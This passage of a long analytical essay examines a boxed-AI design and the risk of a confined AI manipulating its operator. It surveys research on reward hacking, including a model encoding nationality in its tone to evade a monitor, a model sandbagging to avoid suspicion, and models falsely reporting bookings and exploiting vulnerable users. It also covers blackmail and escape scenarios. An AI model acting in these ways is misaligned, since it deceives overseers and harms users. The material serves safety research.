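The space requirements assumption is plausible because a model that tracks the room and the outside world seems to need more memory than one that tracks only the room. To test a rough version of this idea, Cohen and colleagues used the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a set of simulated tasks for learning agents. For each of ten tasks, they found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest layer, and task size by how many numbers describe the task's state.

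Larger tasks generally needed wider networks. A pendulum task with 3 numbers needed a width of 8, while two walking tasks with 24 numbers needed 400 and 1,600. The measure is rough, since two tasks of the same size differed fourfold. The networks also had to choose good actions rather than predict everything that would happen. Cohen and colleagues present the exercise as a sign that researchers can test the assumption, and do not claim to have settled it. They suggest that comparing one environment with another that contains it would be a better test, but they found no existing data for this.

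The assumption might fail because of the operator. An accurate model of the room has to predict what the operator will type, and the operator knows a lot about the outside world. One prize-winning comment in the forum discussion, by David Krueger, was about a model that reuses its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. If a model could do this easily, it might need little or no additional memory to track the outside world, and the penalty would have much less effect.

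### Time, computation and the walls

The theorem does not specify how many episodes must pass before the AI's models become benign for good. Until then, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They argue that the AI would learn very early that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The mentor could also demonstrate this repeatedly. The argument is reassuring about simple schemes to send the operator out. But the stored-reward model also predicts zero reward after the door opens if nobody tampers with the memory, so these demonstrations would not be evidence against it.

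A smaller β makes the eventual guarantee stronger but can slow learning. If β is 0.1 and an accurate model needs ten more cells than a crude one, the AI will prefer the crude model until the evidence favours the accurate one by more than ten billion to one. Designers would have to choose β without knowing how much memory either model needs.

Nobody could run the algorithm. Prior support requires a collection large enough to contain a model of the whole world, and the AI has to compare that model with countless others. Planning also takes far too much computation. Even with only two possible texts at each of 100 steps, the AI would have about 10^30 sequences to consider. Cohen and colleagues compare their work to minimax, a method that plays games perfectly by searching every line of play. Minimax came long before practical programs such as AlphaZero. Any practical version of the algorithm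 would replace the exhaustive search with shortcuts, and Cohen acknowledges that someone would have to check whether each shortcut breaks the guarantee.

The design also depends on the box being secure. One commenter on Cohen's post argued that the real protection is how easily the operator can be manipulated, because an AI that can get maximum reward that way has no need to try anything harder. If the designers picked a strict operator who was very hard to manipulate, breaking out of the box might become the easier way to get reward, and the commenter did not trust a locked door to stop a superintelligent AI. Cohen disagreed about where the safety comes from, but accepted that the design is unsafe if the box is not secure. The proofs also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the box can be built to block only the information channels that physicists know about.

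As the commenter's argument suggests, making the operator harder to manipulate should improve the AI's answers, but it also makes everything else depend more on the walls. This would matter little with a weak system, but it would be hard to know whether the walls were good enough to contain a system that understands physics better than its builders do.

### Blackmail

Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail a more serious concern than a faulty answer. The AI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. Since it does not care what happens outside, it would have no reason to prevent the damage once it had the rewards.

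They give two reasons for thinking this is not extremely dangerous. First, the AI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does, knowingly or not, after leaving the room. A threatened operator could therefore prevent the damage by doing nothing outside, so it is very hard for the AI to make a credible threat. Second, a threat to cause a global catastrophe is probably not the most believable threat the AI could make.

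The first reply works well against an explicit threat, but "doing nothing" can be difficult. The operator is supposed to use any research proposal they leave with, and if they might cause the damage unknowingly, they can't tell which actions to avoid. The safe course would be to throw away everything the AI produced in that episode. A threat also doesn't have to convince an expert if it frightens the operator. Requiring operators to press the button at the first sign of a threat would help. If an operator pressed it sixty steps before the end, the AI would lose up to 60 points, so it would gain from making a threat only if it expected the operator to break the rule.

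### Scoring the operator's predictions

In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues also describe a variant in which the operator gives no reward at all. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and types the probability c that it will happen. The AI's aim is to maximise the score

log c if the event happens, or log(1 − c) if it does not.

Suppose the operator would have said 50 per cent, but says 80 per cent after talking to the AI. With natural logarithms, the score rises from −0.69 to −0.22 if the event happens and falls to −1.61 if it doesn't. The AI therefore does best by making the operator a better forecaster. It predicts outcomes from a log of past results, using a method that treats the log as independent of the AI's texts, so according to its predictions, nothing it writes can change the outcome.

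This is a clear improvement for factual questions, because a convincing falsehood would usually lower the score. The AI might still ignore the operator's question, so the events to predict would have to be related to it. In the forum discussion, Cohen imagined asking an earlier version how to cure cancer and getting a lesson in economics, because the operator had more to learn about that subject. Like the counterfactual oracle, this variant has no way to score a moral question.

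### Short horizons in trained models

Researchers have since tried a related idea on AI systems they can train. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval as a way to prevent reward hacking. A system hacks its reward when it gets a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. The researchers distinguish hacks that take a single step from hacks that need several, such as making a test easy and then passing it.

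Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise the reward for its current action plus the rewards that follow. MONA instead trains it to choose the action a that, in situation s, maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. A system trained this way can still learn long-term plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer. BoMAI plans across every step of an episode, so it could use early answers to raise the scores of later ones. MONA normally removes that incentive too.

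In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code was much better.

In another experiment, the model rewrote invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh.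 A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. With MONA, the model made about as many correct decisions as it could without using nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the applicant's nationality. They suspect that its earlier training, rather than a penalty for being caught, had taught it to avoid the subject.

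The last environment was a small grid in which a program had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in, so the program could score twice by first pushing another block in front of the camera. Programs trained with long horizons learned to do this, but those trained with MONA did not.

The overseer's estimate must not depend on what happens afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model later made, the loan model learned to hide nationality again. This is the same kind of failure as an oracle passing a message to a later run of itself.

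Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a trained model as the overseer. In data released with the original work, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases. MONA with a perfect overseer led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time. With Heath's best trained overseer, the program also never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. A program that has barely learned the task has probably not learned to cheat at it either, so this result is weak evidence about whether imperfect overseers are safe.

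Even when MONA works, it prevents a system from learning a brilliant strategy if the overseer does not see the point of its steps. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that baffled top players and turned out to be excellent. Because of this limitation, they intended MONA for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of 2025, whose mistakes people could still mostly detect and correct. Developers have a commercial reason to train on final results instead, since this makes it easier to train agents that carry out long tasks. But according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), rewarding only the final result leaves the steps in between unconstrained, and agents can find bad shortcuts.

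Cohen and colleagues wrote BoMAI's goal directly into its algorithm, but a network trained on short-term reward may, like a trained oracle, end up pursuing something else. The essay *Non-myopia stories* collects explanations of how this might happen, and treats an AI that cares about events beyond its training episode as a sign of a flaw in training. Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that although MONA removes the training incentive for hacks that need several steps, a model might pursue them for other reasons, such as a character its developers gave it.

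Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that an AI that seeks reward for a single action may be less likely to try to take over than one that seeks it for a whole episode, and would be just as useful in typical cases. It also warns that training away AIs that seek reward in obvious ways could leave others whose motives are harder to detect. A developer who found no sign of long-term goals would therefore still need to check whether the tests could have revealed them.

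The protection a short horizon gives also depends on the size of each step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small for the system to do unacceptable harm within it. In a conversation, the natural step is one reply. In the experiments on persuasion, a single 200-word message could change opinions, so one reply may be too large a step when the harm is a change in the operator's mind. MONA leaves an incentive to cause that change, because a system that earns reward from a person's approval can gain by making its action look better to that person than it is.

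## Why the operator's mind remains a target

A system that earns reward one action at a time, or whose rewards are final before the door to the operator's room opens, has little to gain from changing the outside world, but its reward still comes from a person. In the design by Cohen and colleagues, text that makes the operator more trusting or more easily impressed raises the reward while the operator is still in the room, so sealing the room does not prevent this kind of manipulation.

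Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* in 2019 and argued at length about it with Michael Cohen. Cohen accepted that the design guarantees nothing about what happens to the operator. They disagreed about how much harm this could do and whether people could safely correct it.

### An answer that sounds right

In Wei Dai's example, the operator asks whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. They do, but the AI says "no" to keep the operator in the room. If the AI can earn 1 point at each of 100 steps and has to answer after the tenth, it could lose the remaining 90 points by answering honestly. A single score for the whole episode would remove that loss.

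But the single score still depends on what the operator thinks of the answer. Suppose an anxious operator would give 0.9 for a reassuring "no" with a good explanation and 0.7 for an alarming "yes". The AI would say "no" even if the true answer were "yes", and the operator would learn the truth only after the computer had recorded the score. Cohen replied that his claims cover only tasks that an operator can turn into a reward without leaving the room. Such tasks include giving an answer that sounds plausible to the operator, but not giving the true answer to a difficult question.

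Another commenter described an AI that recommends building wind farms. The advice looks good, but the wind farms kill birds, and pests multiply. By then the AI has already collected its reward. Fixing the reward early removes the AI's incentive to influence the outside world, but it also removes any penalty for advice that fails there.

For some tasks, designers could do without the operator. Cohen suggested having the AI propose a protein as a string of letters. A machine would make the protein and measure one of its properties, and the measurement would set the reward. The AI would then have no operator's opinion to influence, but Cohen noted that the security of the box would matter more, because the box would contain a machine that builds what the AI describes. Nobody has a comparable measurement for a research plan or a moral argument.

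### A worldview that makes the operator generous

Cohen asked how likely it was that something like hypnosis would be the AI's best way to get reward. Wei Dai put the probability above 90 per cent if the episodes and answers were long enough, but was more worried about less exotic methods. The AI might talk the operator into a worldview that implies people should be very generous to it, or it might give a series of answers that feel extremely insightful and make the operator want more.

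Changing the operator's outlook can pay better than flattery, because it raises every later score in the episode. For illustration, suppose honest work earns 0.8 at each step. The AI needs 20 steps to win the operator over, and its answers earn only 0.6 during that time because they stray from the question. After that, the operator gives 1 for everything. In an episode of 100 steps, honest work earns 80 points and persuasion earns

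20 × 0.6 + 80 × 1 = 92.

In an episode of 30 steps, honest work earns 24 points and persuasion only 22. The two are equal at 40 steps.

Designers could therefore make the system safer by limiting the number of exchanges and the length of each answer, as Wei Dai suggested. These limits help more against persuasion that takes time than against a single strong message. In the experiments on political opinion, 200 words had about two-thirds of the effect of a whole conversation. The limits also leave less room for the complicated proposals that make such an AI worth consulting.

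The operator may keep the new outlook after the episode ends. The AI doesn't plan for this, because it places no value on rewards from later episodes. But an operator who left the room more generous yesterday may return more generous today, and the AI then needs fewer steps to finish changing their outlook. Over many sessions, the operator could come to hold a view that the AI wouldn't have had time to instil in one. Using a new operator for each episode would prevent this, but it would also lose the experience that makes someone a better judge.

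Cohen thought it plausible that the AI would tend to make its operators devoted to it in some sense. He did not expect this to be catastrophic, because most people with an unusual motive cannot take over the world, and the AI has no reason to teach them how. His general rule was that surprising things happen when something is optimising for them, and otherwise they usually don't.

The rule is persuasive for outcomes that require many unlikely steps, such as an operator who gathers weapons and allies, but less so for outcomes close to the one the AI is aiming for. People who come to believe something that seems profound often tell others, and Wei Dai's main fear was that bad ideas would spread this way.

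### Correcting the mistake by trial

Cohen and colleagues call deception of the operator "not a dangerous failure mode", meaning that designers can tinker with the setup until it works, as they do with current AI systems. In their scenario, people discover that a convincing solution was faulty and come to understand the problem better. A team of operators then goes in to hear a new proposal, and in the next episode asks for the best argument that the proposal will fail.

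In the forum discussion, Cohen imagined sending in an eminent cancer researcher to ask the AI for a research proposal. The researcher would then leave and test it. Even if the proposal was worthless, the researcher would return knowing one more approach that doesn't work. Cohen expected the AI to produce a correct idea eventually, because it would have to impress a judge who knew more each time.

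Wei Dai replied that the AI would also choose its criticism of a proposal to sound good. The operators would therefore need to hear the objections to each objection, and then do the same for the next proposal. If every answer has three plausible objections, following them all for five rounds means hearing

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363

objections to one proposal. Designs that set a second AI against the first are meant to automate this search.

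Cohen's method works best when a test can show that the operator was wrong, as a drug trial can. No trial will reveal that a hospital planner has come to care less about very old patients. The planner is also unlikely to report a fault, because the AI's answers now seem better than before. Designers can't fix a system by trial and error if nobody notices its faults.

Paul Christiano complained more generally that the design produces "answers that look good to a human" but may not be good. He expected anyone who relied on it to fall behind people whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions. Operators who worried about falling behind would have a reason to skip the slow rounds of testing that Cohen's reply depends on.

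### A second person to watch the operator

Cohen also proposed dividing the room in half. One person would talk to the AI, and a second would watch the first for signs of hypnosis or attempts to communicate. In one version, the observer could only end the episode. In another, the observer could set all the episode's rewards to 0.

An illustrative calculation shows how good the observer would have to be. Suppose honest answers earn 0.80 on average, and answers that win the operator over earn 0.95. If the observer catches a share p of the attempts to win the operator over and cancels their reward, each attempt earns 0.95 × (1 − p) on average. This is less than the reward for honest work when

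p > 1 − 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.16.

The observer therefore has to catch only about 16 per cent of attempts, which is encouraging, but the figure rises with the difficulty of the question. If honest work on a hard problem would earn only 0.30, the observer has to catch 68 per cent. False alarms raise the figure too. If the observer cancels the reward in 5 per cent of honest episodes, the average reward for honest work falls from 0.80 to 0.76, and the observer has to catch 20 per cent of attempts.

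The AI will also prefer whatever kind of influence the observer is worst at spotting. An operator delighted by a manipulative answer may look just like one delighted by a good answer, so an observer might notice 90 per cent of hypnotic trances but only 5 per cent of the cases in which the operator is merely very impressed. Impressing the operator would then earn 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, more than honest work earns.

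Cancelling every reward is a much stronger deterrent than ending the episode. Suppose the AI works honestly for 90 of 100 steps and earns 72 points. Over the last ten steps it could earn 8 points honestly or 9.5 by winning the operator over. If the observer can only end the episode, the AI risks only the 9.5 points from the last ten steps, so the observer again has to catch 16 per cent of attempts to deter it. If the observer can cancel every reward, the AI risks 81.5 points to gain 1.5, and catching 2 per cent is enough.

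The observer also needs protection from the AI, because an observer who can read the screen is exposed to the same arguments as the operator. Hiding the screen leaves the observer with only the operator's behaviour to judge by.

A capable AI may also adjust its behaviour to avoid suspicion. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. A model that had gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An AI that reasoned this way about its operator might avoid making them too enthusiastic.

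### The danger of repeated repairs

Cohen cared less about whether the observer would work the first time than about being able to keep improving the arrangement. Wei Dai objected that these repeated attempts would increase the risk. Suppose there are many ways to manipulate an operator, and a few of them would lead to catastrophe. If designers block the first manipulation and keep running the AI until they get a useful answer, they may encounter many more ways to manipulate the operator than if they had switched to an entirely different design after the first failure.

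For illustration, suppose 1 per cent of the forms of manipulation are catastrophic and each try meets one form at random, independently of the others. The chance of meeting at least one catastrophic form in n tries is

1 − 0.99^n.

If one form in a hundred is catastrophic, the chance of getting at least one catastrophic form is 1 per cent in one try, about 10 per cent in ten and about 39 per cent in fifty. If only one in a thousand is catastrophic, the chance over fifty tries falls to about 5 per cent.

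In practice, the result of each try would depend on earlier repairs. A good repair might block a whole family of tricks, so the designers would need fewer tries. But the AI would use the most rewarding trick still available, not a random one, and people would probably block the crude tricks first because those are easiest to notice. If the catastrophic tricks are mostly subtle, later tries are more dangerous than early ones. Abandoning the design helps only if the replacement does not earn its reward by pleasing a person, because otherwise it is another try.

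Cohen still thought that manipulation for reward within an episode was unlikely to be catastrophic, since the AI would not be aiming at catastrophe, and he invited others to give their views. The disagreement depends largely on what share of the forms of manipulation is catastrophic, which neither of them had a way to measure. Fifty tries would carry almost no risk if the share were one in a million, but would be reckless if it were one in a hundred.

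### The "safety valve"

The commenter who attributed the design's safety to the operator's weakness called that weakness a "safety valve". An AI wireheads when it gets reward by interfering with the source of the reward instead of doing its task. The commenter argued that an AI that can do this easily, by manipulating its operator, has no need to look for a way out of its confinement.

The AI would then be much less useful, because once it was capable enough, it would sway the operator whenever it expected honest work to earn a reward of less than 1. The setup could therefore never solve a problem harder than swaying the operator. Cohen accepted this limit, but he expected swaying the operator to be hard compared with other tasks.

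He answered the safety argument by saying that a secure box leaves the AI with no goals outside the room, however strict the operator is. If the box is not secure, he did not think people could save themselves by promising the AI a high reward for meeting a few arbitrary requirements.

Cohen is right about a perfect box, and the commenter's point applies to one that might have flaws. But an AI that maximises expected reward does not prefer an easy method to a hard one unless the difficulty reduces its reward. Suppose swaying the operator has a 99.98 per cent chance of bringing full reward, and seizing control of the computer has a 99.99 per cent chance. The AI will try to seize the computer, even if that takes far more work. The commenter recognised this possibility and limited the argument to cases where it does not arise.

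*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* applies a related idea to AI systems in general. Developers could satisfy some goals that an AI might pick up by accident, such as a desire for reward, using few resources. Refusing to do so could needlessly turn the AI into an opponent. The essay recommends that developers consider satisfying these goals as long as nobody has caught the AI behaving dangerously and doing so would not make the AI less useful or create a substantial risk of giving it more ambitious unintended goals.

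A developer who simply gives the AI its reward does not have to let it manipulate anyone, whereas the safety valve works only if the operator is easy to influence. A change in the operator may be acceptable if the main worry is that the AI will escape, but if the worry is that the operator's values will change, the safety valve allows the harm people wanted to prevent.

### What training on approval teaches

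Nobody can run Cohen and colleagues' algorithm, but developers do train language models on people's approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what models can learn from such training. The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, training made approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely.

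In one test, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs down when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another test, users described a problem such as a temptation to use drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then had only 2 per cent of the users respond this way, and gave them backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the backgrounds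 did not say that the users were gullible.

Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, often showed no increase after training. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as the original. A developer who relied on these tests would have missed the behaviour. Finding it requires examining conversations with the kind of people the model has learned to exploit.

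The experiment with the vulnerable minority suggests that a confined AI's operator would be unusually exposed to manipulation. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the paid raters who score its answers during training, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The exception is a rater who talks to the model before scoring it, because the conversation reveals information about that person. An operator in a sealed room has such a conversation in every episode.

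Williams and colleagues also tried to repair the training by adding conversations from safety datasets. The harmful behaviour remained common even when these conversations made up 75 per cent of the training data. The additions did improve the model's scores on the safety tests, which could have given developers false confidence.

They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the problem, and in the booking test it stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect. This is a small example of what Wei Dai feared from repeated repairs, since blocking an obvious form of manipulation led to a subtler one.

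The simulated users make it hard to know how often this would happen with real people. In one test, simulated users who took up a harmful habit then had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, and training on longer ones, of up to ten exchanges, was unstable and did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that a model would learn to change someone's worldview over many steps.

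Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who check their answers to factual and coding questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering, which nobody had asked for. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes as a whole had weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Because the update also changed other things, the episode is weaker evidence about the effect of the ratings than a controlled experiment would be.

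Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied what a model does when it believes that its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards something different from what its developers want. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who demand honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders demand finishing the task at all costs.

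Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its work.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run. In a second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports to regulators, the late version was again much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted.

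Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless habits, such as whether the model wrote its code with single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over the preferences of users or company leaders, or over European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

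They repeated the method on models whose training by Redwood Research had taught them to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 percentage points to 86 after this training. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. The results show that training can make a model give more weight to what its scorer wants, but not that the model would try to change what the scorer wants. The grader was a program that ran fixed tests, so the models could not persuade it. An operator who reads a model's arguments before scoring them, though, can come to want something different during the conversation.

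## How changed values could hold back moral progress

An operator who comes to want something different while talking to an AI may still want it after leaving the room. Cohen's sealed-room design gives the AI no plans for the outside world, but in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai argued that it could do lasting damage there by accident. The fear was that operators would spread "bad but extremely persuasive ideas" and that these would greatly reduce what humanity could ever achieve. The argument has five steps:

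1. The AI looks for the text that earns the highest score, which may be a persuasive view of the world.
2. The operator still holds that view after leaving the room.
3. The operator passes it on, and it spreads.
4. Enough people, or enough powerful people, become attached to wrong values.
5. Moral and philosophical problems that a good future depends on go unsolved.

The AI's reward gives it a motive for the first step. The other four steps happen where the AI isn't trying to achieve anything, so each needs separate support.

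### After the operator leaves

The shift in value priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured had almost disappeared by the next task, but changes in moral views can last longer. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which judges an act by whether it follows moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges it by its effect on everyone's well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.

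Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they leaned toward rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they leaned toward outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. In a second experiment, the shifts also affected how people judged contested public policies.

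The experiment by Lyu and colleagues is stronger evidence than the smaller one by Teng and colleagues, which always pushed participants toward the middle of the scale. Lyu and colleagues assigned people to the two chatbots at random, so a general drift in answers cannot explain why the groups moved apart. However, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered their earlier answers. Two weeks is also short compared with the years someone might hold a moral view.

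There is much less evidence that an idea would spread. Suppose each person who adopts it convinces 0.8 others on average. The idea would reach an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 people, including the operator, before dying out. If each person convinced 1.2 others, it could keep spreading until few people were left to convince. The AI would choose an idea that persuades one isolated operator, perhaps after hours of tailoring it to them. The operator would then have to explain it to friends it wasn't tailored to. But people would pay unusual attention to an operator with early access to a very capable AI.

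Cohen replied that, as a general rule, surprising outcomes are unlikely when nothing is optimising for them. He also compared the worry to the fear that the first nuclear reaction might set the atmosphere on fire. People were right to ask whether it would, because the temperatures were unprecedented, and a very capable AI may also produce unprecedented states of mind in its operator. Wei Dai answered that the concern was more specific, since persuasive ideas tend to spread.

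Cohen then said that, for this to happen, enough powerful people would have to become so entrenched in absurd values that humanity missed even a satisfactory outcome. He and Wei Dai agreed that a superintelligence could probably cause this on purpose, so they disagreed only about how likely it was to happen by accident. Cohen suggested looking at history for examples. He did not think Christianity had spread readily enough, or conflicted badly enough with a satisfactory future, to count as one.

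Christianity is a partly reassuring example. Some Christians used scripture to defend slavery and others used it to attack slavery, so the religion left its followers able to change their minds. But it is only one example, and people from societies it shaped are not neutral judges of its effects. If it had permanently prevented some kind of moral progress, they might not know. Wei Dai had earlier mentioned Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible cases of people exploiting flaws in one another's judgement. Nazism shows that terrible values can take over a state and do enormous harm, but its rule ended in military defeat after twelve years, so it does not show that such values would last.

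The last step depends on Wei Dai's view of philosophy in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). Dai describes philosophy as a slow, general way of handling questions for which people have no established method. Like a computer that can revise its output at any time, it may eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody watching can tell whether it has finished. A society that stops revising too early could be stuck with a wrong answer, and a powerful civilisation that acted on that answer could waste resources on an astronomical scale.

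One commenter objected that philosophy is good at asking questions and identifying parts of them that the sciences can answer, but bad at finding answers itself. If so, a future built on finished philosophical answers may never have been possible. People could still lose the ability to notice that a question is open, which would be a serious loss but harder to measure.

Wei Dai's conclusion depends on every step holding. Once the AI has found its persuasive idea, four steps remain. If each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence happens about 6 per cent of the time. If each has a one-in-ten chance, it happens once in 10,000 times. Nobody knows the real probabilities. The experiments give fairly good evidence that the operator's views could change for weeks, but the spread of the idea and its permanence are mostly conjecture.

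### Values outside familiar situations

In 2018 Wei Dai had suggested more broadly that human values share a weakness with machine learning systems. These systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and an image classifier can mislabel a picture that someone has altered very slightly (an adversarial example). Human values, similarly, may make sense only in a small region around familiar situations and lead to almost random judgments outside it. The suggestion does not depend on the AI being confined or seeking reward.

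An AI that sincerely wants to help could corrupt the values of the people it serves. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. It might offer pleasures that part of them cannot resist, like a much stronger version of today's addictive games. It might also produce a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument, perhaps because someone asked for the best argument it could find. An AI that searches for what people like most can end up finding things they like only because their judgement has failed.

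In one of Wei Dai's examples, you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Instincts that people formed in ordinary life give little guidance on whether you may switch it off, or whether it matters that you saved the game first but never meant to resume it, or that identical creatures are living in another copy. Leaving the game running could also be wrong, because it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

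Another commenter took the opposite view, trusting instinct more than reflection. On this view, if someone's theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, the gut feeling that this is wrong is the safeguard. Wei Dai came to think that instinct and reflection should check each other. That is sensible, but both can fail together, for example when people reason their way to what they already wanted.

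Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. He argued that such reasoning has also worked in settings very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas an image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to one it learned from. Wei Dai replied that explicit reasoning might reach the right answer given enough time and friendly discussion, but is often wrong before then. Shah agreed, on balance, that there are probably wrong but extremely persuasive arguments.

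Shah's evidence is strongest for science and engineering, where failures such as a collapsed bridge expose bad reasoning. Moral reasoning gets that kind of correction less often and more slowly. People's success in reasoning about distant galaxies is therefore weak evidence that they would reason well about the creatures in the game.

Shah also thought that much of the problem was getting people to agree, and that technical research could help with this only to a limited extent. If operators accept that important moral questions are still open, their AI can gradually expand what it does and ask for approval before doing anything they would find strange. Wei Dai doubted that people would coordinate well enough. Asking for approval is also risky if people's judgement is fragile, because the AI would have to know which questions it could ask without changing its operator's values.

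Christiano accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He described his disagreement with Wei Dai as mild and quantitative, about how important the problem was and how much extra work on it would help. He also suggested that an AI could answer to an idealised version of people, with plenty of time to think and protection from outside pressure, rather than to people as they are.

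Wei Dai had proposed a similar idea, in which the AI's final goal would refer to what a group of idealised people would conclude, and the AI would learn from real people in the meantime for practical reasons. If the real people became corrupted, the AI might later be able to work out the idealised answer without them. Shah worried that the idealised people, thinking in safe, familiar surroundings, would misjudge situations they had never been in. He withdrew the objection after Christiano replied that they could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. But someone would still have to specify the ideal deliberation, and a mistake there would affect every conclusion the AI drew from it.

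One commenter raised a more basic objection, asking how values could be wrong about themselves. An image classifier makes a mistake when it disagrees with the people who label the pictures, but a person's values have no comparable standard. The commenter expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, and thought that anyone who argued them out of this indifference would be changing their beliefs about the situations, not their values.

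Wei Dai answered that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value you hold because a cosmic ray struck your brain is more arbitrary than one you learned as a child or can justify in depth, and a value that comes from random extrapolation is more like the cosmic ray case. This reply works if people would want to remove such accidental values once they discovered them. But the hospital planner may now endorse caring less about very old patients, and whether his change is an error depends on what moral progress is.

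### What counts as moral progress

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, moral progress brings people's beliefs and practices closer to those truths. People who stopped defending slavery corrected a mistake, and a society that began defending it again would be repeating the mistake even if everyone in it was content. Wei Dai's phrase "wrong values" can then be taken literally.

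Anti-realists deny that there are independent moral truths, so they need another standard for moral progress. The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers one in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He treats morality as a social technology that people developed because their sympathy for one another was too limited for them to live together well. Progress means solving the problems that this limited sympathy causes, and it does not have to lead toward a fixed destination. By this standard, an AI holds progress back if it makes people less responsive to those their practices harm.

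In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people can extend moral concern to strangers when they feel reasonably secure, but tend to narrow that concern when they believe outsiders threaten them. If this is right, an AI could hold back moral progress by making its operator feel threatened, without making any moral argument. For example, a year of accurate but alarming reports about foreigners might be enough to narrow the operator's concern.

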